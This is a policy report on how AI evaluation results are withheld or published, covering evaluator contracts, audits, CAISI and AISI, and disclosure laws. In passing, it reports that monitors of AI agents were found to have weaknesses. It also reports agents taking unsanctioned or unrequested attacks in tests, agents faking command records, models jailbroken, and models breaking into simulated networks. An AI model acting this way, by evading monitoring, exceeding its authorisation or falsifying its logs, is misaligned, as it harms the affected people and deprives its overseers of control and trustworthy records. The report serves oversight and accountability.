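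In July, before the investigation began, METR had proposed much deeper access for cases like this. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The three investigators read transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access to it too.

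Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They said this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A contract that guaranteed a right to publish wouldn't remove this pressure as long as developers could decide whom to invite next time.

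### What a formal audit would change

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check developers' safety claims. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which led the work, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The top two aren't yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

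They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later model, also discussed Anthropic's planned redactions to the public version. Discussing the redactions takes little work and is valuable to readers who can't see the redacted passages.

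Under the AVERI proposal, a company could correct factual errors in an audit but couldn't unduly influence the conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary or a redacted version. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

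A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Other professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay within the 15% limit, or ten to stay within the 10% limit. Because there are few companies at the frontier of AI, Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher, and they want progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. In one possible model, all developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose each company's auditor.

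Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could gain money or influence from more auditing. This is a reason to examine the details carefully, but the paper's argument about payment goes against their interests, because following it would limit how auditors can earn money.

### Confidentiality or a right to publish

There are good reasons for some confidentiality. A company that expects every document it shares to become public will share fewer. OpenAI might not have told METR about internal incidents without a confidentiality agreement. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as their training methods.

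The strongest reason to withhold findings is that they can expose faults the developer hasn't yet fixed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Employees of METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI and also found weaknesses. If the evaluators had published instructions for evading the monitors before the companies fixed these weaknesses, a dishonest employee could have used the instructions, and future models might have learned them in training.

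None of this justifies letting a developer block a conclusion because it is embarrassing. If developers can do this, the public learns little from a favourable report, and an honest developer can't prove that its clean record is real. A developer's employees and customers may also rely on a test that found something quite different from what they assume.

A guaranteed right to publish could lead some evaluators to lose access. Suppose a developer would admit all five evaluators in the earlier example if it could block their findings, but only two if they were free to publish. With five, the developer has an 83% chance of learning of the fault and the public has none. With two, the developer and the public each have a 51% chance. The five confidential tests are better if the developer would fix the fault without public pressure, but the two public ones are better if it would ignore the fault.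 Developers differ in how they respond to bad news, and outsiders have the most reason to insist on publication when they know least about how a particular developer would respond.

A better contract could keep most of the benefits of both. For example, it could give the developer 15 business days to review the report and then let the evaluator publish it. Without a deadline, a developer could delay a report until it had replaced the model and nobody cared about the result.

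The contract should also list the only acceptable reasons for redaction, such as trade secrets, unrepaired weaknesses, personal data and information that would help someone cause serious harm. Developers could abuse even a short list, because they could call almost anything about a model a trade secret. An independent mediator could settle disputes quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose mediation for disputes over access, and it would work equally well for redactions.

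Most importantly, the evaluator should always be able to publish its overall conclusion, even if the evidence has to stay private. For example, it could say that it had found a serious weakness in a company's monitoring that the company hadn't yet fixed, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. Under METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked a statement like that if it depended on private information.

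Finally, the contract should require a public notice of the test that states the evaluator, the model, the scope, the dates and who paid. The existence of an unreleased model may be secret, so the notice could wait until the release or for six months, whichever came first. A notice would have prevented the FrontierMath dispute and revealed any company's unannounced exit from METR's four-company project.

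Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements, and that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, recommends minimum standards for these contracts. The forum's first standard requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they all insisted on the same terms, because a developer could no longer get a report more to its liking by switching evaluators.

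### Protection for people who test without permission

Someone who tests a closed model without signing a confidentiality agreement can publish without the developer's approval, but the developer can close the account they need for testing.

Honest testing can look like misuse. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons has to ask it hundreds of alarming questions, and the developer's monitoring system may not distinguish her from a terrorist. Many companies forbid such requests in their terms of service. She could lose her account during the study or face a legal threat when she reports her findings.

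In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. The second promise matters more for most tests of closed models, because a researcher without an account can't run the tests and so has no findings to publish. Existing American policy gives only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to use the main computer crime law to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue them or close their accounts.

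Brundage and colleagues also recommend a safe harbour, which is legal protection for good-faith researchers and auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice. A sensible version would require researchers to avoid other people's data, report serious faults privately first, and give the developer a set time to fix them. It wouldn't protect someone who got dangerous instructions out of a model and posted them online.

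Evaluators who do sign contracts need protection too. An embedded evaluator might find evidence of a serious danger that is outside the agreed scope and that the confidentiality agreement forbids them to mention outside the company. The agreement should allow them to report it to the authorities without asking the developer first, even if the public can't yet be told.

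## What have government testing bodies published, and what have they kept back?

A government that tests AI models with its own staff doesn't have to negotiate with an outside evaluator over who may publish. Since June 2026, the two best-known government testers have diverged on publishing their results. White House officials told CAISI, the American centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. AISI, its British counterpart, kept publishing, and in December it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built.

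### What CAISI told the public about DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. That September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

Some of the results concerned security flaws, which buyers find hard to test for and companies selling the models have little reason to publish. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious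 instructions meant to divert them from a user's task.

The announcement also had a political message. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear "that American AI dominates". In May 2026, however, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro model cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). Readers could reasonably have doubted that CAISI would publish a result that favoured a Chinese company, because Lutnick's department promotes American business. CAISI had also committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, which stopped it from picking the ones that made American models look best.

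The May report's main finding was that DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed American models by more than DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included tests DeepSeek couldn't have seen, it was closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table gives three of the nine benchmarks.

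| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek's model was 1 to 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the two public benchmarks and 16 points behind on the hidden one. The model may have learned the public tasks in training. The gaps may also differ because PortBench tests a different skill and because scores on GPQA-Diamond are so high that they leave little room for a gap.

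To combine the results, CAISI used a method designed for marking exams. The method estimates an ability for each model, θ, and a difficulty for each task, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

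The report gave the scaffold, the limits on how much text a model could process and the settings for DeepSeek's model. CAISI also checked that it was running the model correctly by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests, and it got the same result. CAISI promised a full description of PortBench and a longer account of its scoring method, and news of the halt broke five weeks later.

### More than 40 assessments and few reports

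By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, including some of unreleased models, but had published far fewer. The total comes from the Commerce Department and appears in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Besides the two DeepSeek reports, CAISI had published an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December 2025. In late 2024, before the Trump administration renamed it, the centre had also worked with AISI on two published tests, one of OpenAI's o1 and one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

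It isn't clear what the Commerce Department counts as an assessment, so these five publications don't imply that CAISI published one assessment in eight. The first DeepSeek report alone covered seven models, and a chart in the second used results from 35. Without a list of what CAISI tested and when, outsiders can't work out how much it hasn't published.

The two tests in 2024 examined American models before their release, but the three later reports covered Chinese models that anyone could download, and used American models mainly for comparison. One reason is the AI Action Plan's instruction that CAISI publish on Chinese models. Another is probably access, since CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking the company, but saw unreleased American ones under voluntary agreements. American buyers therefore learned more from their government about the weaknesses of foreign products than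 about those of the products they were most likely to use.

### How the reports stopped

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Companies can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft after David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises it on AI, urged the president to reconsider.

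The order also calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can hack. It gives this job to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and CISA, which protects civilian networks. They must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

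The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

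The instruction probably came in the week between the signing and the article. CAISI's last assessment before the instruction was the DeepSeek report of 1 May, which was still the first item on NIST's list of CAISI news in early June. White House officials had already made CAISI take down a May announcement of its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported a role for the NSA and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

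Despite the halt, the two governments released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's article. Moonshot AI planned to make the model available for download four days later. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that requires models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt in ten, so the testers warned that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

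This assessment gave the public less information than CAISI's May report, even about results that couldn't embarrass Moonshot AI. The May report named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and gave a score for each. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the July assessment didn't name the top American models and gave only their average score, 76.2%. Hospitals and banks therefore couldn't find out which American model was the most dangerous in the wrong hands, and neither could criminals choosing one to misuse.

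In the same week, NIST opened a separate evaluation platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. It lets researchers and developers test models on data the models can't have seen in training (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It is unclear how many of the scores NIST will publish. The platform starts with image analysis in fields including quantum science, so it doesn't replace reports on whether a model can hack or help make a weapon.

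In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary testing scheme, and it reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later wrote to the group refusing to produce key documents. The dispute concerns how the scheme works, not how any model scored. Some of the scheme's rules may be sensitive, such as the exact level of hacking ability that makes a model "covered". But without the documents, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the government tests models thoroughly or treats rival companies alike.

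The centre continued to publish guidance. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and on 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their limits. The last is for organisations to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

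On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too strong, given the Kimi K3 assessment and the October guidance, but the centre seems to have published no later model assessments by early December. The July report looks like an exception, perhaps because it was joint work with AISI or because it assessed a Chinese model.

The Associated Press article, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. Critics feared that officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the AI industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

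### What AISI published in December

AISI publishes much more. Its blog lists 18 posts from mid-June to late October 2026. Many are about tools or partnerships, but some contain unwelcome findings about named American models. A 28 September post reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

AISI's best-known result came on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a US security firm, helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. In AISI's earlier networks, the designers had planted a route for an attacker to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so an agent had to find its own way to full control of the research systems.

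| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

Mathur gives the counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and explains that an unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The times and costs are in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that rate would be far above what AISI had expected. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but GPT-6.2 Astra did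 so on its first attempt.

AISI published a long list of caveats about the result. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network was small, had no security team watching it, and used none of the cloud services that most real companies rely on. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

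The most important caveat is that AISI made an error in setting up the network, which gave the models more access at the start than it had intended, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, and much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. If AISI had published only "12 of 12", readers would have thought the result stronger than it was. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting points next time.

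Other features of the test may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". AISI based this on unfamiliar behaviour it saw during the runs, not on secret results. As with other tests, the scores show the minimum the models can do.

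The NCSC released advice on the same day, so organisations learned what to do as well as what had happened. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He also said that the test didn't prove they could reliably defeat any well-defended organisation or avoid a capable security team. Among the steps listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he told organisations to:

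- take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there
- repair flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days
- watch continuously for intruders and practise recovering from an attack
- disconnect old systems that nobody can update or monitor.

Haigh admitted that none of this was new. The test result gave organisations a reason to do it sooner, and to redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. He expected open-weight models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027, based on how closely they have followed closed ones so far.

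Criminals could also read the announcement and learn which models were best and what a successful run cost. But OpenAI had already put both Astra models in its highest category for hacking risk, and it controls who can use them. AISI's report added the price of a run and some evidence of reliability. The NCSC's advice could help thousands of organisations, so publication seems to help defenders more than criminals, provided that enough organisations act before an open-weight model matches the Astra models.

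### What AISI keeps back, and what it admits

AISI doesn't publish everything either. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI left out the names of the American models and drew on private benchmarks, whose tasks outsiders can't inspect. Some of AISI's findings reach the public only through the companies it tests, whose accounts of a weakness may be gentler than AISI's own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that CAISI found.

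AISI has reported openly on a failure of its own. In a 2026 incident report, it disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". On 1 October it described how it had since tightened its security and what work remained. Three weeks later it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. These publications warned other testers about their own systems, but they also carried some risk for AISI, because a developer may hesitate to lend a powerful model to a tester that has lost control of one.

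AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, news reports claimed that it would stop receiving new models, but a statement in October said that it had been given access. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so it had access to at least one new model by then. OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and AISI published its results about two weeks later.

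Losing access would delay AISI's work and limit what it could measure. The December test showed what the models could do without safeguards, and AISI could run it only because it had versions with the safeguards switched off. With the public version, a failure might have meant only that the model had refused to help. AISI could still test open-weight models freely, but it would be measuring hacking ability that closed models had already had for months.

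This gives developers some influence over AISI, much as they have over private evaluators. AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that AISI will publish findings a company would rather not see. It is harder to know whether AISI softens such findings or leaves some out. A legal right to test models would remove most of that doubt.

### The security case for secrecy

A government has good reasons to keep some results secret. The NSA studies how foreign spies break into networks. It could use that knowledge to build far more realistic tests than a university can, but only if the tasks, and anything that would reveal them, stay secret. Secret tasks also can't end up in a model's training data.

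Publishing even just the score from such a test could be harmful. Suppose the government announced that an unreleased model had defeated 80% of the defences in copies of its own networks. A hostile government would learn which company to steal from, and that most of those defences were weak. It would be much safer to repair the networks before publishing the score. The June order was a step towards this, because it required the Department of Homeland Security to issue directives on federal cyber defence within 30 days.

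The testing is also voluntary, so companies may show the government fewer unreleased models if they expect it to publish what it finds, as they might with a private evaluator. The government may therefore protect the public better by keeping its results secret if that lets it learn more about the models.

Stopping all publication has one advantage over withholding only the alarming results, because readers can no longer take a missing report as a sign that a model is dangerous.

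These arguments are strongest for tests that use secret intelligence and for models that nobody outside the company can use, and much weaker for CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download and test. Officials seem to have accepted this in July, when they let the Kimi K3 assessment appear. The risk of hacking also doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know that a model costs less than its rivals or repeats Chinese government propaganda, both of which CAISI had measured. A short pause while officials sorted out what was sensitive would have been reasonable, but by November it had lasted five months.

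### What defenders, buyers and legislators lose

Buyers have lost a check on developers' claims. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. A business considering the cheaper Chinese model needs to know which estimate is more accurate, and a small business can't afford to run its own tests.

In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. CAISI has the staff and private benchmarks to look for such differences, so this is a bad time for it to stop telling buyers what it finds.

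American defenders can still read AISI's reports and the NCSC's advice for free, and private evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI publish too. CAISI's silence therefore does less immediate harm than it would if no other government tested models. But it leaves Americans relying on a foreign agency for public facts about American products, and that agency could lose access to the models at any time. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

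A government tester that publishes its methods and results can also give developers and their critics a common set of facts. Developers have reason to play down the dangers of their models, and critics may exaggerate them. Publishing protects the tester too, because if officials pressed CAISI to soften a finding, other researchers could repeat the test and notice that the results didn't match. If the results were secret, nobody outside the government could tell, so secrecy makes the reports of White House oversight more worrying.

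Withholding results hurts legislators most. Some can get classified briefings, but they can't use that information in public debate or show it to voters. They also have to set CAISI's budget. One bill in 2026 had an appropriations ceiling of $20 million, while a draft of another would have authorised $100 million. It is difficult to argue for the larger sum when almost nobody can see the agency's recent work.

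Secrecy is harder to defend when the government acts on what it has learned. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. Unless the government publishes at least the main finding, customers can't tell whether they lost a product because it was dangerous or because its maker had fallen out with the White House.

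The House committee's report has a public text of about 50 pages and a classified annex. CAISI could split its assessments the same way, publishing the model's name, the overall score and the method, and keeping the sensitive tests in a classified annex for Congress.

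## What do laws and public commitments require to be disclosed?

White House officials stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction. Developers have less freedom to withhold information, because California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest ones to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers. Most of these laws require only summaries, and none requires anyone to publish an unredacted auditor's report. They rarely apply to a university team that builds an agent on someone else's model. By early December 2026, only California's transparency law and the European rules had taken effect.

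### Who has to publish what

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A smaller developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

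New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires them to describe their safety practices "in detail", which California doesn't. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same thresholds and adds a yearly audit.

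The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake helped to draft. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can also use another method. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

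Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a full report on each model. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and includes random samples of inputs and outputs from its tests. The developer publishes a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

The table also covers two Californian laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

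| Law | Who is covered | What the public gets | What goes only to officials | What may be redacted | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets; details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | January 2026 |
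| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Same as California | Same as California | Developers register from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state approval | The state's criteria for approving auditors | Auditors' yearly reports on their methods and funding, with no stated duty to publish them | Same as SB 53 | State sets criteria by January 2028 |
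| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | A register of auditors and their procedures | No routine reports; the audit goes to the audited company | Trade secrets in the auditor's procedures | January 2029 |
| EU AI Act and safety code | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

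### How much a summary can leave out

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 60 hacking tasks and it completes 33 of them. Two outside evaluators take part, and one warns that the scaffold was too weak to show what the model can do. In its report under SB 53, the developer might state that it tested the model for hacking, found the risk acceptable and involved two outside evaluators. A court might decide that this contains too little to count as a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum level of detail. The developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but not their findings, the model's score, the tasks or the method of elicitation.

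Many capability results also fall outside the duty. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A bank therefore can't rely on SB 53 to find out how often an agent cheats on ordinary office work.

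A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it only uses internally, even if thousands of its employees use it. Lending a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it. Large developers must normally send California a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York and Illinois have similar rules. Illinois also requires large developers to publish their release summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make it easier for outside readers to compare models.

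Reports of serious incidents are also confidential. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The law covers incidents that cause death or injury, and catastrophes on the scale described above. The only other category that might fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of the agents faked records of their commands, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents meant to evade OpenAI's monitoring and how much this increased catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI had to file a report, the public had no right to see it. From January 2027, California will publish only yearly reports that combine incidents and omit names.

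A ban on misleading statements may do more for readers than the required summaries. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. If a company announced that its model couldn't help with biological weapons after its own tests showed that it could, the state's attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Outsiders can't sue, and they may not know that the contrary tests exist.

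SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal testing agreement forbade a developer from revealing a finding, the developer could argue that it didn't have to include the finding in its California summary.

### Will the public see the audits?

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The law sets no deadline for completing the audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

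The report on an Illinois audit must explain any important ways the developer broke the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and describe how the auditor worked. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers will therefore learn much more about the audit than they usually do about an early-access test under a private contract.

But the auditor only has to check whether the developer complied with the Act, including its own framework. If a developer promises "appropriate testing" for biological risks in its framework and then gives its model a short quiz, the auditor may conclude that it kept its promise. A developer that promised three specific tests and skipped one would fail the audit, even if it had done far more testing. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A thorough auditor could still go further, because the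 audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, and it is hard to judge a safety claim without looking at the evidence behind it.

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But developers can make auditors work on company premises and restrict them from taking notes or removing copies. An auditor under those restrictions may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes months later. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. However, the Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

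State officials can ask for a copy of the audit report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but the Act doesn't clearly explain how.

California will approve AI auditors, but companies do not have to hire them. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), calls these auditors "independent verification organizations" and requires expertise in assessing AI risks. Its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, argued in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess these risks. If someone sues a company for harm its AI caused, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised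 standard, so companies have some reason to pay for one. They could then publish a favourable report and keep an unfavourable one private.

AB 1405 requires auditors to give the audited company a report of their results, the evidence for them and any important gaps in the auditor's access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It also sensibly bars auditors from checking their own earlier work and makes a former employee of the company wait a year before auditing anything they had significant responsibility for there. But the company doesn't have to show the report to anyone else. A customer who hears only that a registered auditor examined a model won't know whether the auditor found it satisfactory or lacked access to important evidence.

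New York dropped its proposed audit requirement before finalising the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, although the state's regulator may add publication rules later. The European code generally expects outside evaluators to test the most dangerous models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators along with their own, subject to confidentiality agreements, but the code doesn't require them to publish the evaluators' reports in full.

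The federal government has only a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could have all three without publishing any findings. Because the accord isn't legally enforceable, nobody could use it to make a company release an audit, whereas Illinois will be able to do so under its own law.

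### Do the rules reach universities and grantees?

Most university teams are exempt in practice because they don't train frontier models. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, far more than an ordinary research grant would cover. The revenue threshold wouldn't exempt many large universities, because their revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

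New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, but California doesn't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York and Illinois limit their laws to nongovernmental organisations and people, so a government laboratory wouldn't be covered even if it trained a frontier model.

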